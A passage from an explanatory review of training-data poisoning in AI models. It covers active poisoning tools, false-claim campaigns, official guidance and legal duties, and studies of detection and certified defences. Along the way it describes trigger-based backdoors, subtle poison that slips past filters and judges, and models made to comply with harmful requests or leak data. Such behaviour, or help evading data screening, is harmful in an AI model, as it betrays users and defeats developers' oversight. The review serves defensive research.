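They propose several defences but tested none of them. Developers could strip comments during extraction or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive copies of a page to find newly added text. Stripping comments would be simplest but would also remove genuine discussions. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so it could make a large difference by changing its default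 settings.

### Poisoning tools that are already running

Some people already openly try to poison training data. Landymore reported that the operators of the Poison Fountain project say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners who support the project forward crawlers' requests to its server, which generates new text or code for each one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, examined Poison Fountain's output together with that of Nepenthes and Iocaine, two "tarpits" that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Three researchers checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output and found at least one error in 68% of the documents. One was a fluent baseball report about a team that doesn't exist, the Fort Worth Astros. Much of the code used real functions wrongly or had its logic reversed.

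To measure how much had reached Common Crawl, they collected addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit as serving such output, and checked every archived page from the first half of 2026. Three of the eight addresses had entries, totaling 564 distinct documents. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's tarpit, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three addresses. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which nobody had disclosed on Reddit.

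The researchers then reproduced the filtering pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The table shows the share of documents that passed each one.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

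Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary web pages did, mostly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Among pages that passed the language test, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. DCLM's low pass rate for this text doesn't show good detection, because its pipeline also rejected almost all the genuine documents.

The filters removed text based on its format. Most of Poison Fountain's text looks like technical documentation, and 97% of the removals came from a single rule that requires most words to contain a letter. The same rule removed real documentation even more often. Of the 27 hand-checked text documents that survived FineWeb, 23 contained errors. Tarpit pages were also filtered by format. When the researchers rebuilt the blogger's tarpit with their own text, 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb, but only 16.4% passed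 without punctuation at the end of each paragraph.

Code passed filtering most easily. StarCoder2's data-preparation pipeline accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. About two thirds of the poisoned code was defective before filtering, and about the same share of what remained was defective afterward. The pipeline takes files from code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to a repository, a step that one tool already automates.

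FineWeb itself contains at least one page from the Nepenthes maze. It draws on crawls up to June 2025, by which time Common Crawl had captured 53 of the maze's pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of these crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one maze page, which was nonsense about the Red Sox and Las Vegas. The two crawls had captured 36 maze pages, and the researchers' copy of the FineWeb pipeline lets through 3.0% of such pages, so they expected to find about one.

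These results support checking where data comes from as well as what it looks like. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers use public disclosures to find such sites, and test code and verify facts when no disclosure exists. Vasilios Mavroudis, an author of the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat data the way manufacturers treat supply chains and verify their sources more carefully.

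### Intent and demonstrated effect

Poison Fountain shows that people want to damage AI models and that some of their material reaches a public archive, but not that they have damaged a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, and the 14 archived documents are far fewer than 250, though the comparison is loose because Poison Fountain's documents contain varied errors and share no trigger. The project also depends heavily on its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

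Members of another Reddit forum want to spread false claims through AI models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the forum r/poison and reports 46,000 followers, while Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. Its best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search summary showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) attributes the error partly to the forum's posts and partly to the AI combining several sources poorly.

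This was a failure of AI search, which reads web pages when a user asks a question, and does not show that the posts had changed a trained model. The false date of death was 7 June, and Dellinger reported the error on 25 June, which leaves little time for a company to collect the posts, train a model and release it. The same applies to the journalist quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his website and saw chatbots repeat it within 24 hours.

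The posts could still enter later training sets, as the wider movement hopes. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as making future models less useful. Developers who collect text from Reddit can't rely on Reddit to remove these posts. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the content is clearly satire.

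### What nobody can yet measure

The studies of real data all rely on public archives and public filters. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they keep, and their private filters may be stricter or looser than the public ones. Released collections also lag behind, and FineWeb's crawls ended about half a year before Poison Fountain started, so researchers can't use FineWeb to tell whether that project has reached a training set.

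Searching a collection for known poison doesn't work well. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried to trace Poison Fountain by its errors, but each confirmed error appeared only once in 2,000 documents, because Poison Fountain's server writes new text for every request. The phrases that recurred came from ordinary sources. A program that looked for invented names in code flagged 61.5% of genuine names as fake. The researchers could identify the archived documents only because they knew the addresses.

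This method finds only people who announce what they are doing. It misses an attacker who posts comments or buys an expired domain without announcing it, so live collections may contain more poison than the few cases found so far.

Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test these attacks by planting poison on real websites or editing Wikipedia, and they have not done so. Nobody has therefore measured how often a planted comment stays online until a crawler copies it. No one outside the AI companies has been able to check whether such text has changed a released model, because that would require access to the training data and, for a convincing test, a second model trained without the suspicious documents.

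## What do guidelines on training data require, and what do they leave unsettled?

Much of the official advice on training data comes from ordinary computer security. Cinà and colleagues base theirs on design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. They recommend access control and audit trails, which limit and record who changes the training data, and monitoring the system to notice an attack early and find its cause. Developers can also make their data harder for an attacker to predict by randomising collection, for example by gathering data at different times and places.

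These measures work best when the developer knows the contributors. A hospital that trains a model on its own records can list the staff who may edit them. A company that trains on web pages can restrict access to its own copy, but the people who write the pages can poison them without that access. Randomised collection hinders outside attackers only if they depend on timing, so it does little against a poisoned page that stays online for months.

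### Official texts and their legal force

Most of the official texts are voluntary. NIST describes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks cited earlier, as voluntary guidance. The March 2025 edition was still current a year later, apart from minor corrections. For targeted attacks, NIST suggests access controls, data sanitisation and records of a dataset's origin and integrity. It warns that finding poison in a large body of text may be very difficult. It also advises developers to treat a finished model as an untrusted component and to design applications to limit the damage from a manipulated output.

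The most detailed guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It does not bind them. In the alert announcing it, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encouraged them to review it.

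The six agencies recommend that organisations use authoritative sources where possible, sign datasets, and record every change. They also recommend that buyers check data for malicious material before accepting it and consider requiring a formal certificate from the supplier. For lists of image addresses and Wikipedia snapshots, they recommend much the same fixes as Carlini and colleagues: hashes, randomised snapshots and a delay for review.

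Software developers also use a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models, which is published by OWASP, a community project on web security, and has no legal force. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) summarises the fourth entry, on data and model poisoning, as covering attacks that corrupt data and introduce backdoors. The paper matches this entry to two known software weaknesses: failing to verify that data is authentic and failing to check a cryptographic signature properly. Both weaknesses involve forged or altered data, so neither covers a malicious document that really comes from its stated source.

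ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) on 8 December. The document sets baseline security requirements for AI systems that companies intend to deploy. Its thirteen principles include securing the supply chain, tracking and protecting assets, and documenting data, models and prompts. According to WiredGov, it builds partly on a British code of practice, which the UK government planned to update to match.

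Such a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation. This suggests that a company that follows the standard is not legally presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act itself is binding. Its robustness article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The article also covers poisoned pre-trained components, so a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has to consider poison in data it has probably never seen.

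These duties do not apply yet. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment, were due to comply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU said it made these changes partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

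Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose language models as such. Those models have separate rules, including Article 55 for models with systemic risk, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the 2026 regulation did not postpone duties that already applied to general-purpose models.

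### What signatures and records prove

To sign a dataset, a supplier computes its hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the supplier should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with the private key and for this exact file. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, confirms that the public key belongs to the supplier.

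The NSA and its partners recommend digital signatures that future quantum computers could not forge. They also want anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision, so that each change has a named author.

A provenance record lists where data came from and who has changed it since. The agencies recommend an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. When a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, for example, the new version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. One way to build the ledger is to store a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its stored hash. Signing the ledger matters too, because someone who controlled the whole file could otherwise recompute all the hashes.

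A dataset inventory lists the datasets a company holds, their versions and sources, and the models the company trained on each. It resembles a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes software bills of materials among the defences for packaging and distributing models. Against attackers who can influence training data, it lists signing, provenance and scans for poison.

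| Control | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that somebody hashed earlier | Whether the earlier file was clean |
| Signature | Someone with the supplier's key signed this exact file | Whether the content is honest, or whether someone stole the key |
| Provenance record | Who made each recorded change, and in what order | Whether the first entry is true, or what happened before it |
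| Dataset inventory | Which models used a dataset, if the list is complete | What the dataset contains |

The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed records of the origin and edits of a photograph or other media file. They acknowledge that these records can't show whether the content is true.

### Three hundred malicious documents

Suppose a developer buys 500,000 medical questions and answers to fine-tune a chatbot. Three hundred of them teach the model to give dangerous advice whenever a certain phrase appears, even though they are fluent and on topic.

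If an attacker inserted poisoned data after the supplier had signed the dataset, for example by breaking into the download server, the signature check fails. Under the NSA guidance, if a check fails when training is about to start, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

But a freelance writer working for the supplier may have written the 300 documents before the supplier signed anything. Every check then succeeds, because the signature is genuine and the hashes match. These checks show only that the poisoned dataset is the one the supplier approved. The supplier can even issue the recommended certificate truthfully, because it only has to state that the dataset contains no *known* compromised data.

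The agencies also expect the buyer to look for malicious content. If the developer reads 1,000 documents at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 300 is

1 − (1 − 300/500,000)^1,000 ≈ 45%.

The developer would have to read about 5,000 documents to raise the chance of seeing a poisoned one to 95%, and would still have to recognise it.

The records become more useful once somebody discovers the attack. If the supplier logged who wrote each document, the developer can remove everything by whoever wrote the poisoned ones. The inventory then shows which models need retraining. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, which traces an attack on a running model back to the training samples that caused it.

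Now suppose the same 300 documents are spread across 300 websites, in a crawl of a billion pages. The developer has no original version to compare them with, and nobody has vouched for their content. The developer can hash and sign its own copy of the crawl, but this proves only that nobody has changed the copy since the download. Access control protects that copy from intruders, but the attacker only had to publish some web pages. The developer would have to read about 10 million randomly chosen pages to have a 95% chance that at least one of them was poisoned.

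A provenance record of the crawl would list each page's address and download time. If the attacker had used a few domains, the developer could remove them all after discovering one. But the attacker used 300 unrelated sites, so finding one poisoned document reveals little about where the others are.

For web crawls, the NSA and its partners recommend Carlini and colleagues' idea of trusting only content that appears on many websites. If a developer required text to appear on three sites, an attacker would have to publish 900 pages instead of 300. The rule would also discard every genuine page whose text appears nowhere else. Comparing claims instead of exact wording would keep more pages, but the developer would need a reliable way to decide whether two pages make the same claim, and an attacker could still repeat a false one.

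### What the texts leave open

None of these texts sets a numerical limit for poisoning. Article 15 requires companies to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not how much poisoned data the system can tolerate. The European Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but researchers have not agreed on a test for poisoning that it could adopt.

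*Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a checklist that shows what compliance could look like. Its yes-or-no items cover documented accuracy and error rates, reports of robustness tests, evidence of cybersecurity tests such as simulated break-ins, and an alert system for unusual behaviour. A company could meet all of these items without testing its training data for poisoning, although the checklist leaves other matters to be judged case by case.

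A useful limit on backdoor poisoning would probably have to be a number of documents rather than a percentage. A billion-document crawl that was 99.9% clean could contain a million poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to create a simple backdoor.

Duties for web-scale data are even less clear. The NSA and its partners write that developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, must make every effort to filter out malicious data. However, the agencies consider it impractical for now to prescribe methods and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists. This advice is reasonable for a bank that wants to fine-tune a model but hard to follow for a company that pretrains language models, since most of the available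 text comes from crawls. The agencies do not specify how much checking would be enough.

The guidelines also encourage developers to publish evidence that their filters work, such as test results. But they report no test of whether following them makes an organisation harder to poison, and experiments cast doubt on two of their recommendations.

One measure is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, provided there are only a few. Souly and colleagues found that this barely hinders a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can even strengthen one. It may still help against attacks without a trigger.

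The other recommendation is a rule of thumb for telling attacks from data drift, the gradual change in the inputs a system receives. According to the agencies, slow changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. A successful backdoor doesn't change performance on ordinary inputs, so a developer who relies on this rule will miss it.

### Who follows the guidance

There is little public evidence on how many companies follow these guidelines. The clearest sign of adoption is still the six image datasets that added hashes after Carlini and colleagues published their attack. National adoption of the ETSI standard doesn't show that companies use it, because national standards bodies are expected to adopt European standards routinely. ETSI gave them until 30 September 2026, and Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025, according to EVS. Use of the OWASP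 list, which Singh and colleagues chose partly for its "industry-wide adoption", doesn't show that companies check their training data either, because a company can use the list only to name and rank risks.

Companies seem to worry about poisoning. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kumar and colleagues in which companies that work with machine learning feared it more than any other attack on their models.

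## Can poisoned data be found before training?

The NSA and its partners want developers to filter out malicious data but don't prescribe a method. Most data sanitisation methods score each training example for how suspicious it is and remove those above a cut-off. Each method assumes that poison differs from clean data in a particular way, so an attacker who can make poison without that difference can evade it.

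### Removing outliers

The simplest approach is to remove outliers, examples that differ greatly from the rest. The defender needs only the data, converted to numbers. An email, for instance, becomes a list of how often each word occurs. Defenders who use this approach assume that poisoned examples must look unusual, because examples that resembled clean data would hardly change the model.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this assumption with five scoring rules in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. One rule is the distance between an example and the average of its class (spam, say). Another measures this distance only along the line joining the averages of the two classes. The others are the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, the part of the example that the dataset's main patterns of variation don't explain, and how badly a model trained on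 all the data fits the example. In each test, the defender applied one rule and discarded the 5% of each class with the highest scores.

The attacks the researchers took from earlier work all failed against these rules, and they then designed adaptive attacks. Their attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add up to 3% poisoned samples.

The neighbour rule fails when poisoned samples lie close together, because each then has near neighbours. Bunching also helps them pass the rule based on the model's fit, since a model is more likely to fit a group of similar samples than a single odd one. Bunching need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers with two classes, copies of two distinct samples can do as much damage as a more varied set.

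The rules based on class averages are hard to fool by bunching poisoned samples together, because 3% of the data can't move an average far. But because the averages are stable, the attacker can predict which samples these rules will accept and search among those for the most harmful ones.

With 3% poisoned data, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever rule the defender used to filter the data. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets, raising the error rate from 1% to 8% on one and barely changing it on the other. Steinhardt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that no attack of this size could do much harm on the second dataset.

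Removing outliers still limits the attacker. Without the rule on distance from the class average, an attacker could place a single poisoned sample arbitrarily far from the clean data and change the model at will. The rule based on the model's fit also prevented much of the damage when the attacker guessed wrongly how the defender trained the model, so keeping those details secret helps the defender.

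### Methods that need a trial model

Defenders can look for poisoned examples by clustering a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They train a trial model on the suspect data, record the activations for every example, and use an algorithm to sort the examples of each class into groups with similar activations. Stop signs that carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit" may form a small group of their own, which the defenders remove.

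Clustering examples by a model's internal representations can reveal poisoned data only if the poisoned and clean examples form separate groups. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) write in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that doesn't separate from the clean data. The poisoned examples must also be a minority, or the defender will remove the clean ones instead.

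A model's activations can reveal a problem before its behaviour does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on 6,000 examples, some of them incorrect. The share of incorrect examples had to reach somewhere between 25% and 75% before the models misbehaved broadly, but one internal feature linked to such misbehaviour became active at 5%, when behavioural tests still found none. A developer can use this for screening only if they know which feature to watch.

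Influence estimation takes a trained model, a bad output and the training set, and estimates how much each training example contributed to that output. Retraining the model once for each example, leaving that example out, would take too much compute, so many methods compare gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's parameters. Using these estimates to find poison assumes that the poisoned examples contributed more than the clean ones and that the estimates reflect this difference.

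How well poisoned examples can be found depends heavily on the method. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of which carried a backdoor. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar, while a method that also used the model's internal representations found the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

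Influence estimates are better suited to investigating an attack than to preventing one. They can be used only after someone has seen the backdoor work, which usually means they know the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this requirement by looking for the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

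*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

or how much one more example helps. A backdoor that works after few poisoned samples must have a high *s*. To illustrate this, the researchers planted a red square in 1% of a collection of small images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of it. Their actual detector uses a cheaper approximation. It removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, on the assumption that this feature is the backdoor.

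All these methods screen data before the final training run, but the defender first has to train at least one other model. This is expensive for pretraining data, and a small trial model may not learn what the large one would.

### Language models as judges

A language model can screen the examples without any trial training. The developer gives it the text, usually with a description of what to look for, and it returns a verdict or a score. This method assumes that a careful reader could see the harm in the examples.

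A judge's instructions affect how well it detects poisoned data. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested a judge in a set-up where several parties train models on one another's answers. On one type of attack, the judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it gave a verdict immediately, but only 3.75% when it reasoned first. The same defence failed to stop another type of attack. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) instead has its judge decide whether training on many examples like the one it is shown would contribute to misalignment, so the judge can flag an example that is harmless to read.

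Poison made of ordinary text is much harder to find. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes normal-looking mathematics and coding exchanges that make the trained model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. Fifty poisoned samples raised the share of questions that one model reproduced almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. The best filter they tried, an anomaly detector for text, had an F1 score of 0.378. This score combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1.

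### Ten million false alarms

Even a filter that finds every poisoned document can be of little use if it also flags clean ones. Suppose a developer screens a billion documents, 250 of which are poisoned. The filter catches all 250 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10,000,000

poisoned share of flagged documents = 250 / 10,000,250 ≈ 0.0025%

Only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. At one minute per document, checking all the flagged documents would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in four million. The developer would have to check many millions of clean documents to measure a rate that low.

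On a small dataset of 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, the same filter would raise about 48 false alarms, so 84% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned. Much of the research uses datasets like this, and its precision figures don't carry over to web-scale data.

The developer could also delete everything the filter flags without checking it. Losing 1% of a web crawl matters little, because ordinary quality filters already discard most pages. But *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that filters can remove more legitimate examples from some sources than from others, which changes what the dataset contains. It adds that a removal doesn't prove the contributor meant harm. With one real attack per 40,000 alarms, a developer couldn't accuse anyone on the basis of a flag.

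Combining filters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the developer removes a document only when three filters all flag it, and each filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. If the filters' errors were independent, this rule would remove about 1,000 clean documents and 182 of the 250 poisoned ones. The remaining 68 might be too few for a simple backdoor. In practice, the filters are likely to flag many of the same strange but harmless pages and to miss the same poisoned documents written to look ordinary.

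### Poison that passed the filters

*Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026, tested screening on poison of this ordinary-looking kind, which makes models favour a subject that the data doesn't appear to mention. For each of four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom), the researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and two open models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). To measure the poison's success, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind and counted how often it named the subject.

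The eleven defences tested on the data included a control that removed 10% of examples at random. Two filters looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. One filter of each type had no information about the attack. The other word filter was given a clean version of the same dataset, and the other judge was given a full description of the attack and its target, both of which are unrealistic advantages. A sixth defence used GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every answer. Four more looked for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the examples, and the last was a classifier trained on samples of the poison.

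No word filter or judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples. The judge given no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. Both the word filter and the judge caught every poisoned sample of an older backdoor with a fixed trigger word, so the low detection rates were not simply due to faulty filters.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named each subject after training on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

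| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter with a clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge with a description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

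The classifier was the only defence that stopped an attack completely, and it did so only for Stalin. Compared with the control, paraphrasing lowered the average rate across the four subjects from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 mini and from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1. *Phantom Transfer* describes this effect as marginal, which understates it. The individual figures are noisy because each comes from only 50 questions. A version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made the models favour Catholicism, also survived both paraphrasing and the judge that knew about the attack.

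Some of these tests were nearly impossible to pass. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so the clustering methods had no clean majority to compare against. They also used representations from a separate, general-purpose model instead of a trial model trained on the data. The attacker had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove suspicious samples, so the same model predictably found few poisoned samples afterwards. The results are most relevant to a developer who gets a whole dataset from one untrustworthy supplier, and apply less to a web crawl with a few poisoned pages. The samples looked normal to the researchers, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong.

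The problem extends beyond this attack. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

A developer who rewrites all the data doesn't have to decide which examples are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, propose a method that uses a collection of examples the developer trusts. For each training example, a program finds the three most similar trusted ones and passes all four to a language model, which rewrites the training example without any malicious content, using the trusted ones as a guide. The developer trains only on the rewritten versions.

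They tested the method in May 2026 on five backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Each dataset had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. Across four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, rewriting lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, with results ranging from 16.5% to 44.6%. Without the trusted examples, the same rewriting model lowered the average only to 40.2%, about the same as plain paraphrasing (41.0%).

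Halloran and Bhatt also give a proof that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. They treat the rewriting model as being in either a benign or a malicious state. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of benign with examples = *r* × odds of benign without them,

where *r* is the probability of seeing these examples in the benign state divided by their probability in the malicious state. The proof takes *r* to be greater than 1 because the examples come from a benign collection. It therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the 30.7% that remains shows that the method is far from a guarantee.

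The trusted examples mattered more against an attack without a trigger, in which 2% of 5,000 training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests in general. The undefended models complied with 57% to 76% of such requests. Rewriting with trusted examples reduced this to between 26% and 35%, while plain paraphrasing left it at 58% to 73%. Paraphrasing had little effect because it preserves meaning, and the meaning of these examples was what made them harmful, as with Graf and colleagues' false claims about brands. Rewriting with trusted examples still did not restore the models' original safety. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2.1% of the requests before the attack and 33.4% after training on the rewritten data.

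Halloran and Bhatt found that with rewritten data, the average score on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points for the other three. But they rewrote a separate, clean dataset for this measurement, and the benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own medical records or legal documents would also need to know how many details the rewriting loses or distorts.

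The method requires fairly little compute. Rewriting 800 examples took about 68 seconds on one GPU. This and slightly slower training made the whole process 38.5% longer. At that speed, rewriting a billion examples of similar length would take one GPU about 2.7 years, which is feasible for a company with thousands of GPUs. Web pages are usually longer, however, and would take more time.

Halloran and Bhatt report no adaptive attacks. All five backdoors came from earlier research, used triggers such as "Current year: 2024", and were not designed to survive rewriting. Koh and colleagues' experience with outlier rules is a reason for caution, because those rules also stopped every existing attack until somebody designed attacks to evade them. Nobody appears to have tried rewriting with trusted examples on the *Phantom Transfer* data either.

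### If poison looks ordinary

Khaddaj and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why no filter can find every backdoor. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and kept the correct label "cat". A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes classifiers trained on another collection more likely to predict "deer".

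An honest dataset could be identical to a poisoned one if enough people happened to upload the same pictures an attacker would, such as photographs of cats in hats. A filter that uses only the data could not tell the two apart. Provenance records might, but only if they showed something suspicious about the people who supplied the pictures.

Screening can still make attacks harder, because an attacker limited to samples that pass the filter may do less damage or need more samples. The harm that the strongest attack can do with samples that pass is therefore a better measure of a filter's value than the number of poisoned samples it catches. Koh and colleagues judged their rules this way. Keeping a filter secret also helps, because an attacker who can't test samples against it has to guess what it accepts. A developer could publish one filter and keep another private.

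A developer can also check what a model would learn from the data, regardless of who wrote it. If an animal classifier would learn to associate hats with cats, that is a defect whether or not anyone planted the link. But the developer has to think of the unwanted behaviour before checking for it, and few would check whether a dataset of short everyday answers makes a model speak favourably of Stalin.

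An AI agent can detect some attacks that basic content moderation of a fine-tuning dataset misses. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 examine whole datasets for signs of an attack. They tested it on eight such attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the agent detected 23.1% of the attacks when it could only read the data, and 56.2% when it could also summarise the whole dataset, run code, and question and test the models from before and after fine-tuning.

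Judging a whole dataset also eases the base-rate problem. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a company that receives a thousand datasets would have about ten false alarms to investigate instead of ten million. That estimate is rough because Egler and colleagues measured false alarms in only 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless datasets, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm.

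## Can voting among separately trained models guarantee resistance to poisoning?

A developer can limit how many models each poisoned example reaches by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote on each answer. Unlike filters, which try to find and remove poisoned examples, this defence leaves them in the training set. An attacker then has to corrupt enough models to change the result of the vote. The defence is certified because a short proof shows how many poisoned examples the vote withstands, whatever those examples look like.

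### Splitting, training and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the basic method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The developer first assigns each training example to one shard using a hash, a number computed from the example itself. For images, they added up the pixel values, divided the sum by the number of shards and took the remainder. With 100 shards, an image whose pixel values add up to 81,237 goes to shard 37.

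Each example's shard must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to shards in rotation, an attacker who inserted one at the front would push every later example into a different shard and could affect all the models.

The developer then trains one model on each shard. The same shard must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each shard and fixed the random seed. Each model must also depend only on its own shard. The training recipe they adopted rescaled images using statistics from the whole training set, which would have let one poisoned image influence every model, so they recomputed the statistics for each shard.

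Every model classifies each new input, and the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, it returns the one that comes first in a fixed list.

### The proof

Let *V*₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and *V*₂ the number for the runner-up. A change means adding or removing one training example.

Each change alters only one shard, because the hash sends the example to one place and leaves all the others where they were. Only the model trained on that shard can behave differently. The other models learn from the same data in the same way as before, so they cast the same votes. At worst, the affected model switches from the winner to the runner-up. *V*₁ then falls by 1 and *V*₂ rises by 1, which narrows the gap by 2. After *k* changes, the gap is at least *V*₁ − *V*₂ − 2*k*. The winner therefore stays ahead whenever

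*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

No other class can overtake the winner either, since each started with at most as many votes as the runner-up.

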